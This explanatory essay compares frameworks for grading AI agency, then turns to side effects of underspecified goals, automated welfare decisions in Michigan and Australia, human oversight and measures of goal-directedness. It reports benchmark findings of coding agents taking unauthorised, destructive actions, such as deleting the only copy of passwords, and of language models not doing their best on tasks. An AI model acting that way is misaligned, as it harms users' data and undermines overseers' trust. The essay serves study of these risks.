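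AlphaGo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on the other three scales, so neither is more agentic overall. Only three of the six pairs among the four systems have a clear order. Claude with tools outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo outranks AlphaGo. Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than either language model but less generality, so it has no clear rank relative to them. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, in which some pairs have no clear order, a *partial ordering*.

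Like Chan and colleagues' dimensions, these scales come without weights. Adding up the grades with equal weights would produce a complete ranking, with Waymo on 14, Claude on 13, ChatGPT-3.5 on 10 and AlphaGo on 7. Claude would overtake Waymo if generality counted more than twice as much as each of the other scales.

The ranking depends as much on which scales are included as on how they are weighted. Chan and colleagues do not include generality in agency. Without it, Waymo outranks both language models, and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 are the only pair whose order is still undecided. Calling a self-driving car more agentic than a language model with tools therefore implies a position on generality.

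Individual grades are debatable too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has complete mastery of Go, but treat its impact as constrained because it can't change the rules of the game. A grader who counted that mastery as comprehensive impact would raise AlphaGo's efficacy from E.1 to E.3, above ChatGPT-3.5.

The profiles are still useful without a total because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach a different concern to each scale. More autonomy means less human oversight, so the agent needs closer monitoring. More efficacy means a failure can do more damage. Complex goals make an agent harder to check, because an evaluator can compare a program's summaries with human ones but has no such benchmark for a long plan with many trade-offs. A general agent may carry problems from one sector to another and displace more kinds of workers.

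Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialized agents are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' example of a narrow rent-setting program that may have affected a whole housing market, because a system can cause systemic harm within a single market without being general.

Adding tools, memory or hundreds of millions of users to the same model can change its profile, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reassessment.

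### Where the frameworks conflict

| Framework | What it grades | Unit graded | Harm linked to higher grades | Basis for the harm claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | System | Systemic and delayed harm, loss of collective power, unforeseen behavior | Argued, with cited cases |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | System | Larger, earlier and more frequent effects of every kind | Argued |
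| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over program flow | System: the model and the code around it | Growing risk to 9 of 14 values | Surveyed from publications and products, then argued |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Deployment | Less oversight, greater impact, harder checking, wider spread | Argued |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Deployment | Compounding errors, weaker security, careless approval | Argued |

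None of these researchers measured harm at different grades and compared the results. They also don't grade a model by itself, so a company that publishes a single agency score for a new model would leave out part of what the researchers all count.

The frameworks define "fully autonomous" very differently. Mitchell and colleagues use it for an agent that writes and runs its own code, and Feng and colleagues for one that leaves its user only logs and an off switch. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for a system that performs all tasks without oversight, and Adewumi and colleagues for one that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A ban based on Mitchell and colleagues' table could cover a programming assistant that runs code only when its user asks, while one based on Adewumi and colleagues' definition would permit an agent that runs unsupervised for months, as long as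 someone else had chosen its goal.

The frameworks also conflict, less visibly, over reliability. Shavit and colleagues count independent execution only to the extent that the system reliably achieves its goals, so an agent that books flights without approval and often books the wrong ones would score low. Chan and colleagues would score the same agent high for directness of impact, because its bookings take effect even when they are wrong. Researchers who studied many such agents could find that harm rises with agency as Chan and colleagues define it but falls with agency as Shavit and colleagues define it.

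Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is distinct from both performance and generality. This is hard to reconcile with their components of agenticness, because a system scores higher on goal complexity if it can achieve a wider range of goals, and higher on environmental complexity if it succeeds in more settings.

The later frameworks largely drop Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness, which is how far a system acts as if built for one measurable objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity sounds similar, but a system can score high on one and low on the other. AlphaGo does little except maximize its probability of winning, so it would score very high on goal-directedness, yet it has the lowest goal complexity of the four systems.

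Lassiter and Bent do include goal-directed behavior among their five dimensions, alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent). But by goal-directed behavior they mean the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, which is again closer to competence than to how strongly a system pursues a target. The tests they collect for environmental interaction also measure competence. In one navigation test, an agent that reaches its destination by a route twice as long as necessary gets half the credit for that attempt. In a test of tool use, an agent gains a point for the best use of a tool, loses a point for misuse, and loses half a point for ignoring a better tool. Neither test measures what an agent would damage to reach its goal.

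## What goes wrong when a system gets a goal but no method?

Chan and colleagues gave no direct argument that underspecification causes harm, but one follows from the fact that most goals can be reached in several ways. Naming only the goal leaves open all the methods that prescribing one would rule out. A competent system given only the goal can still use the method that would have been prescribed, or choose a better one, so it should do at least as well at the stated goal.

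The methods also differ in their *side effects*, which are changes that were not part of the goal and that the principal did not want. Suppose a checklist for freeing up disk space names the temporary files to delete. A technician who follows it won't delete the family photographs, even though the checklist never mentions them. A program told only to free up space may delete the photographs first, because they take up the most room. Because the program can choose its own method, it can find better solutions than the checklist, but also harmful ones like this.

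### Why nobody can list every constraint

Adding a list of things to leave alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the list will always have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing an AI system's reward function with a contract between people. A complete contract would set out what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, and economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one. The parties can't foresee everything, thinking through what they can foresee takes time and money, and some conditions that matter are impossible to prove to a court. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

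Designers of reward functions have the same difficulties, and they also value things they don't know how to express in a form that a machine can learn from. Adding measurable targets can make matters worse. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car may need to weaken the easily measured reward for speed to protect cooperation with other drivers, which is hard to measure.

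People nevertheless work under incomplete contracts all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, and now a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom add implied terms. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. She can also work out what these terms require in a situation nobody discussed with her.

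A general rule against disturbing things would not give the robot the worker's judgment. If the boxes contained medical equipment that patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that machines will need some way to consult norms outside their reward function, as the worker does.

### What happens to the things left out

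*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person values *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources limit how much she can have. She gives a robot an objective that covers only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot increases that objective as far as the limits allow. Each feature has a minimum value.

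Their first theorem states that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every feature omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. This would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

To see the harm in a simple case, suppose 100 units can be split between two goods. The true value of a split is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The system's objective includes only the first good.

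| Units of the mentioned good | Units of the omitted good | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Each row scores better than the one above by the system's own measure. Moving the first 25 units lowers the true value by only about 0.5, so someone who checked the system at 75/25 would see little wrong. Moving the next 25 lowers it by 3.7, and the last unit alone accounts for almost a quarter of the total loss.

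If the same system started from a 10/90 split instead, it would first raise the true value from 12.6 to 14.1 and then reduce it. Early success with an incomplete objective is therefore weak evidence that the objective is safe to leave in place.

The loss in this case stops at 10 because a good can't fall below zero units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for a loss without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact.) Then, for any level of value, the robot will eventually take the world below that level if at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor.

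These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. An omitted feature is harmed only if protecting it conflicts with the objective, as with the vase, which is in danger because walking around it takes longer. The model also assumes that the robot optimises as far as it can, but a system that stopped at 75/25 would lose only 3% of the true value. For this reason, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the work among studies of limiting optimisation power as a safeguard.

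The model also concerns an incomplete goal, which is different from a missing method. The two cause harm together. An omission from the goal matters much less when a program follows a fixed procedure, because the program can't divert resources from the things its goal omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted feature unchanged. Any gain by its objective is then a real gain, but the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the person to keep updating the objective to cover whatever she currently cares about most. In the two-good case, switching the objective from one good to the other whenever the split reached 60/40 would keep the true value above 14. Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and the person keeps watching, so delegation saves her less labour.

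### When a vague instruction suits the principal

In the cases so far, the principal wanted a good outcome but failed to describe it. A principal may also prefer not to describe what she wants. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants privately saw ten die rolls. For each roll, participants earned as many cents as the number they reported, so falsely reporting a six earned them up to five cents more than telling the truth.

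In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine through one of three randomly assigned interfaces. With rules, they stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. With examples, they chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. With a goal, they set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and the results below for that study's machine interfaces cover only those who did.

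| How the reports were made | Participants who cheated or asked the machine to cheat |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 5% |
| By a machine, from explicit rules | About 25% |
| By a machine, from examples | About 50% |
| By a machine, from a broad goal | About 85% |

The two studies produced almost the same rates. The measure was strict for people who used the dial, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

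In these experiments, people could get a dishonest result by giving the machine a broad goal, without explicitly asking it to cheat. Köbis and colleagues believe this makes cheating feel less wrong. A vague goal can therefore lead to harm even when a system does exactly what its principal hopes, as it did here.

A third study limits this conclusion. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about 25% said they had asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, still well below the rate with the dial. Participants also did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from human agents. The chance to be vague was evidently not enough to produce the dial's rate of cheating, and having profit as a setting may encourage cheating in a way that a blank text box doesn't.

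About half of the human agents refused when told to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned money by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on cheating in that specific task. But someone has to foresee each task to write such a ban, and the same difficulty makes contracts incomplete.

### AI agents with incomplete instructions

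Researchers have recently tested agents by removing information from their instructions. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 practical computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total. They scored every run against the complete instructions, including rules the agent had never seen.

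| What the instructions left out | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents without stated constraints finished as often as in the complete version but broke the constraints almost every time. A user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed this. An agent can't follow an arbitrary rule that nobody has mentioned, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience, but the result shows that nearly all of the agents' good conduct in the complete version depended on the instructions.

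Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents respond when an instruction has a gap they can detect. They built 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an outdated branch of a project, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. When the instruction named a unique target, agents changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several candidates fit, agents still acted in about 60% of runs, but they changed the right thing and nothing else in only 8.6% of the runs in which they acted.

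Agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. However, several of the models were small, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation requests that many real deployments use.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unauthorised actions during harmless tasks. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to quickly tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords. Across paired scenarios, removing the statement of what the agent was allowed to touch raised the rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios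 were designed to provoke the behaviour, so ordinary use may produce less of it.

All these tests vary how much the agent knows about the goal, the target or the limits. None compares an agent that follows a step-by-step procedure with the same agent given only the goal. The tests support the claim that incomplete instructions cause side effects in systems that choose their own methods, but they don't measure how many a prescribed method would prevent.

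### Do better models fill the gaps?

This problem may fade as models get better at inferring what users leave unsaid. The box-carrying robot had only its reward to learn from, while a language model was trained on a great deal of text about vases and why people object to breaking them.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, a user and a colleague want to listen to a podcast using one of the colleague's earbuds each, and a good assistant will notice that the phone's sound balance favours one ear and correct it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks, while a small open model managed 4.9%. These percentages don't estimate everyday performance, because the researchers discarded tasks that all the leading models passed and didn't let agents ask questions. The comparison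 between models is more useful, but it supports the reply only in part, because GPT-5 scored 44.9% while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 20.5% and 33.7%.

Huang and colleagues found a sharper mismatch, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions and the lowest with incomplete ones. The two models stopped to ask questions that nobody answered, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the ranking stayed the same after the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped.

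Better models are also better at carrying out a bad guess. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) includes 30 ambiguous tasks in its test of agents that operate a desktop computer. One task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and one deletes everything. Claude Opus 4 set out to do something undesirable in 56.7% of these tasks, compared with 76.6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Opus carried it through in 46.7% of tasks and Qwen in only 20.0%, because Qwen often failed to finish what it started.

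An agent can't fill some gaps by inference. If two files both fit the description "the old one", only the user knows which she meant, so the agent has to ask, but agents seldom do. In Huang and colleagues' incomplete versions, they asked in about a tenth of runs with three of the harnesses and just over a quarter with the fourth. The researchers estimate that even if those questions had been fully answered, agents would have respected ambiguous or missing constraints only 30% of the time, because most never asked about them.

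The software around a model can change how often it takes unauthorised actions, even if the model itself is no better. Qu and colleagues found such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, a framework that prompts the user before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive products. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. The safer approach requires someone to be available to answer, so *LHAW* (2026) bases the decision to ask on whether the answer is worth the interruption.

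## What is lost when no person stands between system and effect?

When an agent stops to ask its user, a person stands between its decisions and their effects. Removing that person increases what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. The loss can be seen in public benefits, where the US state of Michigan and the Australian government both automated work that caseworkers used to do, and official reviews later examined the damage. Both systems applied fixed rules, had almost no freedom over method and did no planning, so directness is the only one of the four dimensions on which they clearly scored high.

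### What a person in between can do

Suppose a computer wrongly flags a woman on unemployment benefit for hiding some of her earnings because it counted one job twice. If a caseworker has to confirm the finding before the agency asks for money back, they may notice the error. Without that check, the agency will ask her to repay money she doesn't owe.

A caseworker can process only so many files a day, which limits how quickly errors spread. Without that limit, a faulty rule can affect thousands of people before the first complaint arrives.

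He can also phone the woman and hear her side. Some of the facts that settle a case, such as whether she lied or misread a form, aren't in any database. If nobody asks her, she has to find out what the agency thinks she did and then disprove it.

An official who must sign a decision can refuse because he thinks the rule itself is unlawful or cruel, whereas a program will apply the rule until someone changes it. His name on the file also shows who decided, so a court can ask him why, though he may be blamed for a system he couldn't control. Without such a record, people may not learn that a computer was involved. *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, an article in the trade magazine IDM, reports on a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so.

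These abilities affect different parts of the total damage:

wrong decisions = decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone stops the system

A slower process makes fewer decisions in a given time, and error-checking lowers the share that are wrong. Appeals, refusals and records can shorten the time a fault continues, because they bring it to the attention of someone with the power to stop it. Automation usually speeds up decisions a great deal, so both the error rate and the duration of faults have to fall just to keep the total number of wrong decisions the same. Automated trading is an extreme case, since a firm can lose its money before anyone shuts the system down.

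The formula treats all mistakes alike, but some are much harder to undo. A wrong bill does little harm if the agency cancels it the next day. But if the agency has already taken the money out of someone's wages, and she has lost her flat because she couldn't pay the rent, a refund years later won't get the flat back.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reports that Michigan's unemployment insurance system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases going back as far as 2007. During the same period, other cases the computer flagged went to an investigator. The state later reviewed both groups, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017) published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

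| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts of MiDAS instead give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a first review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

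The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator took part, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference. Cases weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and the state didn't explain in its announcement why some went to an investigator. The comparison understates how much the investigators helped if they received the doubtful cases, and overstates it if they received those with the strongest evidence of fraud. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, which may have been unevenly distributed between the groups.

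Even a perfectly matched comparison would combine the effects of several things a caseworker does. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) says that the second group of cases involved both staff and contact with the claimant. The lower rate could therefore be due more to the claimants' answers than to the investigators' judgment.

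According to the state, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer had often been right about the overpayment but wrong about the person's intentions, which are hard to infer from wage records.

The investigators' own mistakes had a different source. Partway through the review of their cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases so far, and that 72% of those reversals came from a single practice. The agency had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13%.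 So most of the errors that got past the investigators came from a rule the agency had accepted, and an investigator who applied it would have had no reason to object. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

Appeals should have caught many of these errors, but the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they missed the deadline to appeal. When people did appeal, judges upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't imply that 92% of all findings were wrong.

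Before the correction, the accused had paid penalties and lost wages and tax refunds. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund 21m* reports that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A $20 million settlement came only after almost nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Welfare entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year, so the scheme averaged the income across the fortnights in that period.

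Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives $500 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

The department had compared its records with tax data before, but only to choose files for a person to examine. According to the royal commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes, officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Spending just half an hour on each notice would have required 250 officers working full time.

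Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters to push people online. In its own pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so it could have expected to bill most people by default. By late January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to it.

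IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Robodebt commission's conclusion that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

The commission judged the absence of officers to be a "key factor", but the scheme's history doesn't show how large a factor it was. The department had also begun to treat tax data as sufficient proof of income, to average by default, to put the burden of proof on recipients and to pursue debts from many years at once. These changes could have done harm even with officers in place. In a manual version in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond.

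Other people could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. Members of the appeals tribunal later set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging in all the others, so the decisions didn't help people who never appealed. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

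The Commonwealth Ombudsman also served as an outside check on the scheme, and after investigating in 2017 reported that its rules met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation. It made the same finding about another official, who had misled a partner department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and cleared four other people. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than three years after the mass notices began. People caused that delay, and the lack of caseworkers explains only why so many debts went out each week.

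### Supervising a machine that usually works

One remedy is to have someone supervise the system and step in when it fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have found that both get harder as the machine does more of the task.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each machine by its degree of automation, using a scheme that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the machine takes over a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. A program that collects wage records for a caseworker would rank low, one that points out discrepancies higher, and one that recommends or issues a debt higher still.

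With more automation, people and machines together performed better on routine work, and people had less to do. But when the automation failed, those with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when the machine chose the action as well as analysing the information. A caseworker who only receives a recommended debt may have to start from the beginning when something looks odd, whereas one who has to assess the discrepancy himself already knows the case.

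Whether extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how bad a failure is. Suppose it saves $1 on each routine case but adds $200 to the cost of each failure. It then saves money overall if fewer than about one case in 200 fails. If failures can't be undone and the added cost is $20,000 instead, the limit drops to about one in 20,000.

These experiments always had a person present, so they measure how well people work as a backup, not what happens without one. It's also uncertain how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable.

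Driving research suggests one reason supervisors lose track of what an automated system is doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of studies, found that drivers who did something else while the car drove were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. A highly automated car lets its driver look away, while a car that only controls its speed still requires the driver to watch the road. A caseworker whose computer is nearly always right is similarly tempted to stop checking its output.

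### Approving what the screen shows

People tend to check a machine's suggestions less than they should, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This can make a person's approval nearly useless as a safeguard. Users of AI agents may develop the same habit when they face many requests for permission.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that these policies wrongly assume people can correct an algorithm's errors and biases and make up for its inflexibility. The vast majority of the research he reviews suggests that people can do neither reliably. He thinks such policies can even do harm. An agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected because a person is supposed to check it, and the companies and officials responsible for the algorithm then face less pressure when it goes wrong.

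Adding a person sometimes makes decisions worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and compared each human-AI team with whichever member did better alone. On average, the teams did worse. They tended to outperform their better member when that was the person and to underperform when it was the AI. To improve on an accurate system, a person has to recognize its few mistakes, and anyone who guesses will mostly overrule correct answers.

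This finding weakens the case for caseworkers less than it may seem to. MiDAS was very poor at telling fraud from honest mistakes, so an investigator had plenty of room to improve on it. The experiments also measured how well the teams performed their tasks, not whether someone could get a hearing or whether anyone could refuse to apply an unlawful rule. Making a program more accurate doesn't provide either of these protections.

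Green's argument is harder to answer. Michigan and Australia both had staff who applied averaging by hand, so both would have satisfied a law that merely required a human decision.

### When the person is a formality

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory in November 2025 for setting older people's level of funding for care. Human assessors visit people and collect the data, and the tool then assigns the level. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in many cases, people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were given a lower level of support, and the assessors couldn't override it. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time of a Senate inquiry. Senators later passed a bill to let human judgment prevail, though it still needed the lower house's approval.

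A person works on the case before the tool makes its decision, but nobody stands between that decision and its effect. The tool's directness is therefore high by Chan and colleagues' definition, which would not be clear from counting the people who work on a case.

An intermediary is most likely to reduce harm if she obtains information the system lacks, usually by talking to the person affected. She also needs enough time for each case and the authority to refuse without defending each refusal to a manager who wants the savings. Michigan's investigators evidently had some of these advantages, and their findings held up better than the computer's, but the size of the benefit is unknown because the groups were uneven. An intermediary's review is a formality if she sees only the system's conclusion, has only a few seconds to approve it, or must apply the same rule that produced it.

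Even a careful caseworker can do little about a rule that her agency has decided to defend. Correcting it takes someone who can see the pattern across many cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that departments make their rules available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. These measures don't put a person back into every case, but an auditor who had compared a few hundred averaged debts with actual payslips in late 2016 could have found the fault within weeks.

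Agencies can test their own reviewers just as easily by slipping files with known errors into the queue. If the staff approve nearly all of them, they are not providing a real check on the system.

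## Does stronger pursuit of a goal make failures worse?

The programs in Michigan and Australia applied a fixed rule to each file. If a court had banned income averaging, neither program would have searched for another way to find debts. A highly goal-directed system with a target for money recovered might have done so.

To find out whether stronger pursuit makes failures worse, researchers need to measure pursuit separately from success, because a system can succeed by luck or fail despite doing everything it can.

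### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit does fit the definition, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. An experimenter can test for agency by changing what an action leads to, letting the system learn of the change, and watching whether it behaves differently.

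Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is too cold, so it fails the test. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, the policy of most software trained by reinforcement learning stops changing when training ends, so the training process passes the test but the finished policy usually doesn't.

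That test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure degrees instead, by asking how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain objective. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for its mistakes, gives 0.8 to the move towards the cheese and 0.2 to the other. The mouse's score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability:

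0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. When a goal is so easy that most behaviour achieves it, even perfect success gets a low score, because it is weak evidence that the system was aiming at anything. The score also depends on which objectives the observer thinks to try. A thermostat would presumably score well, since the goal of keeping a steady temperature predicts almost perfectly when it switches on and off. Chan and colleagues' definition also concerns how a system acts, so it is closer to this measure than to Kenton's test.

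Neither method shows how hard a system tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random actions)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model measures blocks accurately enough, when that is its only task, that it should manage 18 cm, but it manages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its poor measurements allow.

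### Language models that don't do their best

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025 on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In some tasks, the models had to measure the blocks first. Each measurement was slightly wrong, but the models could repeat it any number of times. In other tasks, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and passages from Wikipedia disrupted the work.

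Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall on tasks that involved measuring was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so.

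In these tests, high ability did not always come with high effort. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the measure reflects a property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed far below what its abilities allowed.

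The formula covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers also trained a model to keep its answers short, it could be pursuing that goal when it stops measuring early. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because these often made up the simulation's replies, so the results are a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

Everitt and colleagues show that weak pursuit of a goal can also cause failures. An engineer's assistant that checks a bridge's load once, when it could have checked five times, is dangerous because it does too little for its goal. They are more concerned about agents that pursue goals too strongly. They argue that many ethical principles require an agent to pursue its goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

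### Reward hacking

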